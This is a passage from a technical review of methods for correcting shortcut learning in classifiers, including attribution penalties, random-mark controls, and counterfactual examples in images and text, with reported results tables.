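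| Ordinary, no squares in the data | 98.8% | 89.1% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% | 96 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% | 492 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% | 291 |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 1,009 |
| Contextual-decomposition penalty | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% | 451 |
| Reward for the right region (HINT) | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% | 286 |

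The input-gradient penalty removed essentially all of the damage on both datasets with planted squares. The reward worked on digits but not on clothing. Friedrich and colleagues suspect it was too weak to overcome the cue in the clothing images.

These are favourable conditions for a correction. The squares are small, their positions are known exactly, and the researchers chose λ by accuracy on the test images, where the shades were random. A hospital that suspects a shortcut usually has no such images. The best values of λ ranged from 0.1 to 1,000,000 across methods and datasets, so a poor guess could greatly reduce accuracy.

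No method improved accuracy on ISIC19, perhaps because the patches had little effect on the overall score, or because the networks kept using them. A further test supports the second explanation. Friedrich and colleagues built another test set with the same malignant images but with benign images that contained patches. The ordinary network scored 93.0% on this set and 88.4% on the set without patches. With the gradient penalty, the scores were 94.2% and 88.1%, a slightly wider gap. The benign images with patches might be easier to classify for other reasons, but the result provides no evidence that the penalty reduced reliance on the patches.

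Friedrich and colleagues also tested how many masks are needed by training with masks for only a random subset of images. The gradient penalty needed just a few dozen to overcome the squares. Ross had found that the number needed also depends on how training uses the masks. On a toy dataset of coloured squares, switching a network from one rule to another took about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data, but only 50 when every small batch of training images included some marked ones.

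**Switching the penalty on late.** A correction starts with a model that already has a shortcut, but the main experiment did not. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained networks normally for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) before switching the methods on. Accuracy recovered with all the methods except the influence-function and contextual-decomposition penalties. With the gradient penalty, it dropped steeply before recovering. This penalty is very large when it is switched on because the network depends heavily on the marked pixels. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) describes a more general problem with adding such a term, which can push the model in a different direction from the prediction loss and leave it stuck at a poor solution. Anyone who corrects a finished model this way should expect to tune λ.

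### Explanations after a correction

Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of the cue the attribution maps still highlighted. They scaled each map's positive values to between 0 and 1, counted a pixel as highlighted if its value exceeded the average over all the test maps, and calculated the highlighted share of the cue's area. These are the results for DecoyMNIST:

| Training | Measured by input gradients | Measured by Grad-CAM | Measured by LIME |
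|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |

Each penalty had its greatest effect on the kind of map it used in training. The 0.0% is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the square, since training pushed that number towards zero. The declines in the other columns are more informative, because training did not target those maps directly.

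The 32.1% from LIME is the share of the square's area above a threshold, not a share of the decision, so it does not prove that the network kept a third of its shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues also did not report the LIME figure for a network trained without squares. Accuracy is better evidence. The corrected network scored 98.8% on squares with random shades, the same as a network that never saw squares, so the shades can have had little effect on its answers.

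Without that kind of check, Grad-CAM maps can make a correction look successful when it isn't. On ISIC19, the Grad-CAM penalty cut the highlighted share of the patches from 35.2% to 0.9% as measured by Grad-CAM itself, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%.

Newer work finds the same gap between attribution maps and behaviour. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted one of three cues: a coloured patch, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. Training terms that act on attributions increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with random cues by at most 1.6 points on average. Maps closely related to the input gradient improved most, while maps from LIME and other methods that alter the input improved less consistently.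 The accuracy averages include weak cues that left little to correct, but the researchers also chose λ by accuracy on images with random cues, which should have helped the penalties. Training on images of the clothing alone raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average.

### Penalising more than one point

One reason for the gap is that a gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a network switches from "healthy" to "pneumonia" when a corner pixel passes mid-grey. If that pixel is always black or white in the training images, changing it slightly doesn't affect the output, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero even though the pixel determines the diagnosis.

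*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) trains models to give steady answers when the marked features change. Its authors report worst-group accuracy 3–10% higher than with attribution penalties on two real-world datasets. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient but penalise its largest value anywhere near the image:

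λ × max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all changes ξ smaller than ε.

Here m is the mask, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and ∇f is the input gradient. Only marked pixels change, and ε limits how much. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues tried random sampling, a guided search and a calculation that gives a guaranteed upper limit. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of the upper-limit method with that of the ordinary gradient penalty.

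| Training | Digits with grey squares | Skin lesions (ISIC) | Plant disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 85.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Penalty over a neighbourhood | 94.7% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 21 points for the gradient penalty on the plant data. On the skin-lesion data, the gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points, which suggests that overall accuracy can hide a real improvement. But it also lowered average group accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%, and Ghitu and colleagues found that this network had become insensitive to the lesion as well as to the marked area.

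A model can reduce the penalty by responding less to everything, which is a known weakness of this approach. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) deals with this by dividing the gradient on irrelevant parts by the total gradient, so that responding less to every part of the input no longer lowers the penalty.

Ghitu and colleagues are also less optimistic than Friedrich and colleagues about training with few marks. On the digits, the gradient penalty's worst-group accuracy fell quickly as masks became scarcer, while the upper-limit version kept its accuracy until almost no masks were left. Worst-group accuracy is a stricter test than overall accuracy, which may explain much of the difference between the two papers.

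Other recent methods try to avoid hand-drawn masks. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) trains a second model on the cue and penalises overlap between the two models' Grad-CAM maps. This method needs cue labels instead of masks, so someone still has to know what the cue is. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) has a network learn the masks, and warns that poor masks make predictions worse.

### A plant biologist's masks

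Most of these experiments used masks that came with the dataset. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, worked with plant scientists on a problem from the scientists' own research: telling healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. Small discs of leaf lay on agar, a nutrient gel, under a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than an ordinary camera.

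The network reached 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on healthy and infected leaves), which looked too high for such a hard task. Grad-CAM maps showed that it identified infected samples mostly from the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. Measurements confirmed that agar under infected leaves reflected light differently from agar under healthy ones.

A plant biologist examined the predictions and maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers used this judgement to create a mask for every image and simulated the rest of the interaction. They trained the network with a version of the penalty that acts on the gradients of the last convolutional layer. The new maps highlighted only the leaf, often the spots.

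They had no images in which the agar was uninformative, so they made some by replacing the background in the test images with a uniform value.

| Background in the test images | Ordinary network | Network trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the training backgrounds | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole training images | 50% | 82% |

The last row is the clearest evidence of a benefit, because guessing would score 50%. But a network that did not use the background at all would have scored 95% in every row. The drop to 82% means the background still affected the corrected network's answers, although the maps no longer showed it. Some of the drop could come from the artificial edge around the leaf, which changes the image near the boundary.

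The penalty also failed to stop a second network, trained on ordinary colour photographs, from using the background. Schramowski and colleagues explain that the leaf offers less information at visible wavelengths. A penalty increases the training loss when a model uses a cue, but the model will stop using it only if the core feature can provide most of the same predictive information.

### Cues that a mask cannot isolate

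Unlike the agar, which was easy to separate from the leaf, other cues are spread over the whole input. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, studied programs that grade learners' spoken English. Such programs can give too much credit for length. They cite an earlier attempt to fool an essay grader, in which the most successful entry repeated the same paragraphs 37 times. The program gave it the top score, while a human reader gave it the lowest.

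A gradient penalty can't directly stop the program from relying on the length of an answer, because the word count is not one of the program's inputs. It picks up length from the whole sequence of words in the transcript, so a mask that covered length would have to cover the entire answer.

Instead, the researchers penalised the program's scores. They used rank correlation, written ρ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Their training loss is

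L = −ρ(program's score, human mark) + λ ρ(program's score, word count).

Length is partly legitimate evidence, since better speakers tend to say more. Word count had a correlation of 0.66 with human marks and 0.87 with the program's scores. The aim was therefore to lower the program's correlation to the human level. This took a λ of about 0.13, and the program's agreement with human marks remained competitive. A second program, which works from the audio, relied too much on speaking time, and correcting this moderately reduced its accuracy. For both programs, the correlation with an untargeted feature, the speech recogniser's confidence, hardly changed until λ was much higher.

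These results describe ordinary answers. A more direct check would be to pad an answer with repetition and see whether its score rises. The method also works only for cues that software can measure, such as word count. A patient's sex can be a cue in a chest X-ray, but no simple formula measures it and it has no clear outline in the image. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) uses sex labels to split the network's internal features into two parts, one for the disease and one for the cue, and penalises statistical dependence between them.

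## Whether the content of the expert's marks causes the gain

A correction can raise accuracy on new data for reasons other than what the expert marked. Retraining with a penalty also gives the model extra training, adds a second term to its loss and often makes it fit the training data less closely. Any of these changes could weaken a shortcut without help from the expert.

A developer can separate these effects by retraining several copies of the model in the same way and changing only the marks. For the X-ray classifier, one copy would get the radiologist's circles around the hospital marker. Another would get inverted circles, which label everything except the marker as irrelevant, and a third would get circles in random places. If all three copies improve equally, the radiologist's knowledge did not cause the gain. The developer should also keep a copy trained without marks, because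 random marks can harm the model and so make the radiologist's marks look more useful than they are.

### Random marks in visual question answering

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) ran this control on models that answer questions about pictures. Such models often guess from the wording of the question, for instance answering "no" to a yes/no question because that is the usual answer in the training data. The dataset VQA-CPv2 exposes this guessing because the answers to each type of question have different frequencies in its training and test sets.

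Shrestha and colleagues took a trained model with this shortcut and fine-tuned it with HINT, which rewards the model for using relevant regions, or with a similar method, SCR, which penalises the model when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does. Both methods use a relevance score for each region. The inverted marks were one minus the human score, and the random marks were numbers between 0 and 1, either fixed or redrawn on every pass through the data. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

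| Marks | HINT, training set | HINT, shifted test | SCR, training set | SCR, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 84.0% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 71.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn | 71.9% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 49.2% |

Fine-tuning added eight or nine points on the shifted test whatever the marks contained, and the differences between kinds of marks were not statistically significant. The HINT model trained on human marks and those trained on other marks also got the same questions right or wrong about 90% of the time.

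Shrestha and colleagues propose that fine-tuning helps because it makes the model forget the answer frequencies. Suppose "no" is correct for 70% of yes/no questions in training and 30% in the test. A model that always answers "no" scores 70% in training and 30% in the test. If fine-tuning removes this tendency and leaves the model guessing at random, it scores 50% on both. Its test accuracy rises by 20 points and its training accuracy falls by 20, but it still isn't using the picture.

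The results fit this account. Nearly all of HINT's gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with human marks and to 66.9% with fixed random ones. On questions answered with a number, many of which require finding and counting objects, accuracy rose only from 12.0% to 13.8% with either kind of mark. On VQAv2, a related dataset whose answer frequencies stay the same between training and test, HINT with human marks lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

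Shrestha and colleagues then tried a method without marks, adding a loss term that pushes the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, towards zero. When they applied it to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% on the shifted test, and its training accuracy fell less than with HINT or SCR. They recommend reporting both training and test accuracy, because a model that had learned to use the picture should not need a large drop in training accuracy to improve on the test.

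Some of their results suggest that the human marks had a small effect. On questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number, SCR scored 48.0% with human marks and 45.1% with random ones, but random marks did better on yes/no questions, which offset the gap. The significance tests covered only overall accuracy, so these differences could be noise. HINT's attributions also matched human attention slightly better after training on human marks, with a rank correlation of 0.10, against 0.05 for fixed random marks and 0.01 for the original model. Even so, only 30% of HINT's correct answers were influenced most by one of the three regions that people considered most relevant.

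This experiment is also a hard case for expert marks because the marks are on the picture and the cue is in the question, so no mark covers the cue. Training on these marks is like rewarding the X-ray classifier for using the lungs without circling the marker.

### Arbitrary and incomplete masks

Friedrich and colleagues ran a similar control on digits with grey corner squares, where a mask can cover the cue exactly. Their arbitrary mask was a small rectangle at the top or bottom edge of the image that touched neither the digit nor a square. They also tried empty masks and masks that covered only half of the square or, for HINT, half of the digit. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the ordinary network's test accuracy of 78.9%.

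| Method | Correct mask | Half mask | Arbitrary mask | Empty mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +1.0 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +1.8 |
| Influence-function penalty | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +1.5 |
| Contextual-decomposition penalty (CDEP) | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +3.5 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.4 |

The position of the mask clearly matters for the input-gradient penalty. With arbitrary masks, the method gained 3.3 points, which is well within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 6.4). The counterexample method also passed this check, gaining 0.3 points with arbitrary masks.

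CDEP failed this test. Penalising an irrelevant strip of background helped almost as much as penalising the square, and on pictures of clothing it still gave a gain of 12.2 points, compared with 18.4 for correct masks. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that CDEP's reliability is in doubt. Empty masks added little, so the method seems to need a penalty on some part of the image, but not necessarily on the cue. A developer who tested CDEP only with correct masks would have attributed the whole gain to the expert's marks.

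The influence-function penalty had the opposite problem. With arbitrary masks, the model's accuracy varied greatly between runs, and Friedrich and colleagues suspect that training collapsed into random guessing. An expert who marks the wrong thing could therefore make this model worse than it was before.

HINT's result on digits differs from its result in question answering, where random marks worked as well as human ones. The two experiments used different versions of the HINT loss, but they also differ in how much a general weakening of the model can improve its score. On VQA-CPv2, a model can score better just by losing its learned bias towards "no" as a common answer. On the digits, the network has to use another source of information in place of the square, and the correct mask shows where that information is.

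The half masks worked surprisingly well, given that each square has a single shade and the unmarked half still contains everything the network needs for its shortcut. The penalty probably spreads to the unmarked half because the network processes images through small filters that span both halves, and a filter that responds less to one half will respond less to the other. A radiologist's rough circle around a compact token might therefore be good enough. Half masks were less effective on clothing, where the gradient penalty gained 24.2 points from them and 31.1 from complete masks. HINT gained 21 points there from half masks and nothing from complete ones, which is evidence against the idea that better marks always make better corrections.

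Friedrich and colleagues kept the penalty strengths from their main experiment. A stricter control would tune the strength separately for the arbitrary masks, which might have done better with a different value. The researchers also excluded the skin-lesion photographs from this experiment because they had found signs of further cues in them.

### A method that needs true marks

Marks on pictures can help with question answering, despite the failure of HINT and SCR. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined four training terms that use human marks and repeated the random-mark control on three datasets, again with different answer frequencies in training and testing. On CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact masks of the relevant objects, the ordinary model scored 36.8% on the shifted test, while VisFIS scored 43.8% with true marks and 33.3% with random ones. On GQA,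 which has real photographs, the scores were 31.8%, 34.9% and 29.9% respectively. True marks also raised accuracy on unshifted questions, so the gain on the shifted test did not require lower accuracy on the unshifted one.

The 10.5-point gap between true and random marks on CLEVR-XAI overstates the benefit, because the random marks made the model worse. A fairer comparison is with the best method that used no marks, which hid a new random selection of regions of the picture each time during training. It scored 39.1%, so the marks can account for 4.7 points of the gain.

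Ying and colleagues also gave random marks to one term at a time and left the other three with true marks:

| Term | What it trains the model to do | Shifted accuracy when this term gets random marks |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Answer correctly from the relevant regions alone | 36.7% |
| Alignment | Produce attributions that match the human marks | 39.6% |
| Uncertainty | Avoid confident answers when it has only irrelevant regions | 41.9% |
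| Invariance | Give irrelevant regions no attribution | 44.2% |

Sufficiency depends most on the marks, because with fixed random marks the model has to answer from regions that may not contain the evidence. The invariance term, which is the most similar to the gradient penalty, worked just as well with random marks as with true ones (43.8%). This is consistent with the results on digits, where the mask covered the cue itself. In the datasets here, the main cue is again the wording of the question, which a penalty on irrelevant parts of the picture does not address.

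Ying and colleagues suggest that earlier work had misjudged why such training helps. They call an attribution map plausible if it resembles the human marks, and faithful if it reflects what the model uses. To measure faithfulness, they kept or removed the highlighted regions and recorded how the model's confidence changed. Across four million predictions, when the map was faithful, the model was correct about 90% of the time if the map was also highly plausible, but only about 12.5% of the time if it was implausible. When maps were unfaithful, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy. These are correlations, but they help explain how training can improve an attribution map without improving the model.

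### Marks on objects that the model could not see

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that the data had kept these methods from working. Many question-answering models receive a list of objects that a separate detector found in the picture, rather than the picture itself, and the detector makes mistakes. If it labels a cow as a horse, rewarding the model for using that object when the right answer is "cow" teaches the model nothing useful.

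In Reich and Schultz's version of GQA, only 30% of the training questions came with all the visual information needed to answer them, as did 27% of those in the ordinary test and 26% in the shifted one. The marks were also inaccurate, because researchers usually assign them by location, so any detected object that overlaps the relevant area counts as relevant. This method marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, but only 2.6 when Reich and Schultz also required the object's description to be correct.

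They inserted missing objects into the training data and corrected wrong descriptions, then compared the two ways of assigning marks. The table gives the change in accuracy, relative to a model trained on the same data without marks, on shifted test questions with complete visual information.

| Method | Original data, marks by location | Corrected data, marks by location | Corrected data, marks by location and content |
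|---|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +1.7 | +3.9 | +6.3 |
| HINT | −1.1 | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| SCR | +0.2 | +1.4 | +1.8 |

Reich and Schultz did not test random marks, but comparing the last two columns is a useful substitute. The columns differ only in the marks, and more than half of the objects marked by location were irrelevant. More accurate marks helped VisFIS noticeably and the other two methods slightly. With a more powerful network, VisFIS improved on the unmarked model only when the marks matched on content, and HINT reduced accuracy. On a dataset of everyday questions whose marks came from eye tracking, the corrections did not consistently help.

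Reich and Schultz argue in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) that the shifted tests also have a weakness, because a model can answer correctly without depending on the relevant objects. On VQA-CPv2, a standard model answered 36% of the questions correctly this way, and only 14% correctly while depending on those objects. Equal scores on such a test are therefore weak evidence that human and random marks produce equally grounded models, and high scores are weak evidence that a model uses the picture.

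The alternative test keeps the question but changes the relevant object in the model's input, such as from a cat to a dog, so the correct answer changes too. On this test, the same type of model answered only about 4% of questions correctly without relying on the relevant objects. Comparing true and random marks on this test would be a much better check of whether the marks improve grounding.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

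Some newer studies use tests that can resemble this control but don't show whether the content of the marks matters. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with several extra loss terms, one of which compares the model's Grad-CAM maps with reference masks. Removing any of the terms reduced either robustness or the quality of the explanations. This supports including the mask term, but HINT with random marks would also have passed such a test on VQA-CPv2, since removing it would have lowered the score by eight points. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) uses inverted human marks as a training target for the wrong class, not as a control. This raised the AUC for detecting synthetic faces from 0.602 to 0.651 but did not help detect attempts to fool iris scanners.

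Dembinsky and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the content of masks matters. Training on the clothing alone helped most when the cue was a patch or a strongly linked background, both of which the mask removes. It helped less with a tint over the whole image, which remains on the clothing after masking. If the gain came only from general regularisation, it probably would not depend on what the mask removed. Their version of the combined VisFIS objective was less successful than the original. It helped with some patches but often caused a comparatively large drop in accuracy on unshifted images.

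The direct evidence that an expert's marks matter is therefore strongest for the input-gradient penalty and counterexamples, when the mask covers a small planted cue. It does not support CDEP on the planted squares. In question answering, the evidence supports VisFIS, mainly through its sufficiency and alignment terms, but not HINT or SCR on VQA-CPv2. None of these controls used a doctor's marks on medical images. A hospital could run such a control without more of the radiologist's time, by moving the existing circles to another part of each X-ray and retraining a second copy of the classifier.

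## Adding corrected counterexamples to the training data

Counterexamples change the training data by adding images that weaken the correlation between the hospital marker and the diagnosis. A penalty on marked pixels leaves that correlation in place and only increases the training loss when the classifier uses the marker. Adding counterexamples doesn't require gradients, so it works with any kind of model, but someone has to produce the images and label them correctly.

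### Copying an example and changing the marked part

Teso and Kersting's program, CAIPI, adds corrected counterexamples when a user marks part of a correctly classified example as irrelevant. It makes one or more copies of the example, changes the marked part in each and keeps the label. It can fill the part with random values, switch it to an alternative value, or replace it with the same part of another training example from that class. The last option is risky when the cue is strong. Nearly all the other pneumonia images in the simplified dataset also have the marker, so a corner copied from one of them would usually put the marker back.

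Suppose the radiologist circles the marker on all 490 pneumonia images that have one, and the developer adds a copy of each with the marker painted out. The second row of the table shows the result. The third row shows the result when the developer also adds copies of 490 healthy images with a marker pasted in.

| Training images | Pneumonia, marker | Pneumonia, no marker | Healthy, marker | Healthy, no marker | Accuracy of the marker rule |
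|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 490 | 10 | 10 | 490 | 98% |
| With pneumonia copies | 490 | 500 | 10 | 490 | 66% |
| With both sets of copies | 490 | 500 | 500 | 490 | 49% |

If the training data includes only the pneumonia copies, a missing marker is almost no help in predicting pneumonia, since about half of the images without one show the disease, but a visible marker is still a strong clue because 98% of the images with one do. The healthy copies remove that clue. The radiologist's circles would not lead to these copies, because the original healthy X-rays have no marker to circle.

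How the copies change the marker also matters. In the earlier two-feature model, ordinary training gave the marker a weight of 0.84 and the lungs 0.15. Adding one copy of each image, with the marker's value randomised, changed the weights to 0.20 and 0.72, and adding five changed them to 0.06 and 0.79. The marker kept some weight because the original images were still in the training set. Adding one copy of each image with the marker's value reversed brought its weight to exactly zero, because the copies cancelled the link between marker and label in the originals.

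Teso and Kersting tested CAIPI's copies on pictures of clothing with grey corner squares, using a simulated annotator that marked every square correctly. A simple network scored 48% without corrections and 82% with one randomised copy per image. With more copies, it scored higher than the 85% it reached with the input-gradient penalty.

In another test, the effect depended on the type of model. The task had two possible rules, one about the corner pixels of a small image and one about its top row. Every training image satisfied both rules or neither. Teso and Kersting chose one rule as correct and added counterexamples that recoloured pixels irrelevant to it. A linear classifier biased towards using few features moved towards the chosen rule, but a similar classifier without that bias hardly changed.

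### Editing an image until the prediction changes

CAIPI only works if the user can mark a part of the input, and some cues can't be marked this way. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) started from such a case in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*. Toxicologists count follicles, the structures that hold egg cells, in slides of rat ovaries. They separate growing follicles from primordial ones by looking for extra layers of granulosa cells around the egg. Heatmaps of a network trained for this task did not show it using the layers or reveal what it used instead. The researchers then used software to edit images until a classifier trained on the same follicles changed its answer. The edits made the follicles larger or smaller, which suggested that the classifier relied on size.

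Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) turns such edits into training data. For the X-ray classifier, it would work like this:

1. **Choose a target.** The program takes a training image, such as one labelled "pneumonia", and picks the other diagnosis as the target.
2. **Edit the image.** A generative model, which is a network that produces realistic images, guides changes to the picture until the classifier reports "healthy". Without this guidance, the search could find pixel changes that alter the answer but are invisible to people. The 2023 version continues until the classifier is 80% confident, because images right at the boundary between two answers would teach it little.
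3. **Ask the expert.** The radiologist compares the two images and decides whether the edit changed the true diagnosis.
4. **Label the result.** If the edit only removed the marker, the new image keeps the label "pneumonia" and joins the training set. If the edit cleared the infection from the lungs, the 2023 version adds the image as "healthy". The algorithm in the 2025 paper leaves it out.
5. **Retrain and repeat.** The developer retrains the classifier on the larger dataset and begins another round.

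The radiologist only has to judge whether the patient in the edited image still has pneumonia, and doesn't need to name the cue or find it in the image.

The classifier determines what the software changes, so the edits that keep their original label fall into the minority groups. If the classifier relies on the marker, removing it is an easy way to change the prediction from "pneumonia" to "healthy", and this produces a pneumonia image without a marker. The software likewise adds a marker to healthy images that lack one. CFKD can therefore fill both minority groups, including the one that circles drawn on the X-rays would miss.

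For the same reason, the method can work when the training data has no minority examples. An editor can create them from majority images, whereas methods that give minority images more weight need some to exist already. The new images also show as many different patients as the majority group does, while giving ten existing images more weight adds no new patients. The editor must be able to change the marker without changing the disease, which is probably harder if its generative model was never trained on images of one without the other.

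To decide which round produced the best model, Bender and colleagues use *feedback accuracy*. They edit images from the validation set and calculate

feedback accuracy = edits that changed the true class / all edits.

If 30 of 100 edits change the lungs and 70 change only the marker, the feedback accuracy is 30%. This figure should rise as the classifier comes to depend on the lungs. Ordinary validation accuracy can't measure that change because the validation images contain the same marker.

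### Results from the developers of CFKD

Bender and colleagues tested the 2023 version of CFKD on a network trained to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits. They added a copyright tag, a change in brightness or a colour tint to the images as a false cue. As the cue became more strongly correlated with blond hair, the uncorrected network's accuracy on balanced test images fell to as low as 50%, no better than guessing. CFKD brought accuracy closer to the 91% of a network trained on balanced data, even when the correlation was complete. Feedback accuracy rose as accuracy on the balanced test rose, while validation accuracy fell.

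The network trained on balanced data also judged the edited images in place of the expert. In one experiment, its results were similar to those of a human teacher. The researchers judged the follicle edits themselves, in three rounds of 100 edits each. Afterwards, the edits removed granulosa cells instead of shrinking the follicle, but the researchers could not measure the improvement in accuracy because they had no test set without the link to size.

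In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) compared a newer version with other methods on five datasets. The table gives average group accuracy, and its fourth column shows the best result from five other methods on each dataset.

| Task | Cue | Uncorrected | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
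| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue slides | Hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicle type | Follicle size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The first four datasets each had 1,000 training images and a strong pairing between cue and label. CFKD doesn't use cue labels, and the methods that need them received perfect ones. But in most of these experiments, CFKD's teacher was again a network trained on data without the artificial pairing. A hospital that had such data could train its classifier on it directly.

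Two controls help to explain the gains. Adding random edits from the same kind of generative model did not change accuracy on the tissue slides or follicles, so extra generated images alone are not enough to improve it. On the squares, accuracy fell to chance when the teacher accepted or rejected edits at random. This shows that bad decisions do harm, but a comparison with random decisions overstates the benefit of good ones, because random decisions add wrongly labelled images.

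The editing software matters as much as the teacher. On the tissue slides, Bender and colleagues tried three older editors in place of their own, and accuracy stayed at 55.3% or fell. CFKD also helped less when the classifier used features from UNI, a large network already trained on tissue images, raising accuracy from 70.6% to 75.2%.

### A planted patch with a matched control

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, tested more directly whether breaking the pairing causes the improvement. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then continued its training with a faint patch in the corner of every car picture. In a cue-swap test on 9,000 non-car pictures, adding the patch changed 33.5% of the network's predictions, compared with 1.2% before it had been trained with the patch.

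About half of the correction examples were correctly labelled pictures of things other than cars, with the patch added. The rest were cars without the patch, so the set covered both minority groups. A matched control used the same pictures and labels but left out the patch, and a second control used random pictures. Every update also included ordinary training images. The table gives the share of predictions that the patch still changed afterwards, calculated from the average reductions.

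| New examples | Counterexamples | Same pictures, no patch | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| 50 | 0.101 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| 200 | 0.058 | 0.257 | 0.254 |

Further training alone lowered the share by 0.08 to 0.09, however many examples the researchers added. The patched pictures account for the rest of the reduction, and at a budget of 50 they beat the matched control in all five networks. Accuracy on cars without the patch rose from 48.3% to 80.5% at that budget. But even 200 counterexamples left the network almost five times as sensitive to the patch as it was originally.

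Applying the same updates to networks without the shortcut never lowered overall accuracy by more than one percentage point. These were easy conditions, though, because Zhang and colleagues knew the cue and could reproduce it exactly. They note that the experiment does not test whether anyone could find an unknown error.

### Rewriting text so that the label changes

People can edit text examples by hand. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and positive reviews into negative ones. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes.

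Workers' rewrites change the core feature and the label but leave the cue in place, whereas a useful CFKD edit changes the cue and keeps the label. For example, the word "horror" appeared mostly in negative reviews. When a worker makes a negative horror review positive, the word usually stays, so it appears in both the negative original and the positive rewrite. This can happen even if the worker doesn't know that "horror" is a cue.

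Each rewrite took about five minutes and cost $0.65. Kaushik and colleagues compared training on 3,400 original reviews with training on the same number of reviews, half of them rewritten. The table gives accuracy for a small network trained from scratch (an LSTM) and for BERT, which was pretrained on a large amount of general text.

| Test data | LSTM, originals | LSTM, with rewrites | BERT, originals | BERT, with rewrites |
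|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 80.4% | 81.5% | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Rewritten film reviews | 59.6% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 65.9% | 82.7% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 55.3% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 78.0% | 86.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The last three rows are the most important because no one rewrote the text they cover. Both models improved on all three, although BERT had less room to improve.

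Rewrites helped less with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained a model on 1,700 sentence pairs plus their rewrites, 8,300 examples in all. On text from other sources, this model did better than one trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The set with rewrites contained about 70% as many distinct short word sequences as the ordinary set, since each rewrite repeats most of its original.

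### When the edits are too narrow

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how a correct edit can do harm. Suppose the first sentence of a pair describes two children eating pizza, and an editor changes the second from "two children are eating" to "two children are drinking" to create a contradiction. The word "two" now appears with both labels, just as "horror" did in the reviews. But the number of children still matters to the label, and a model trained on many such edits may learn to ignore it. It could then miss the contradiction in "three children are eating".

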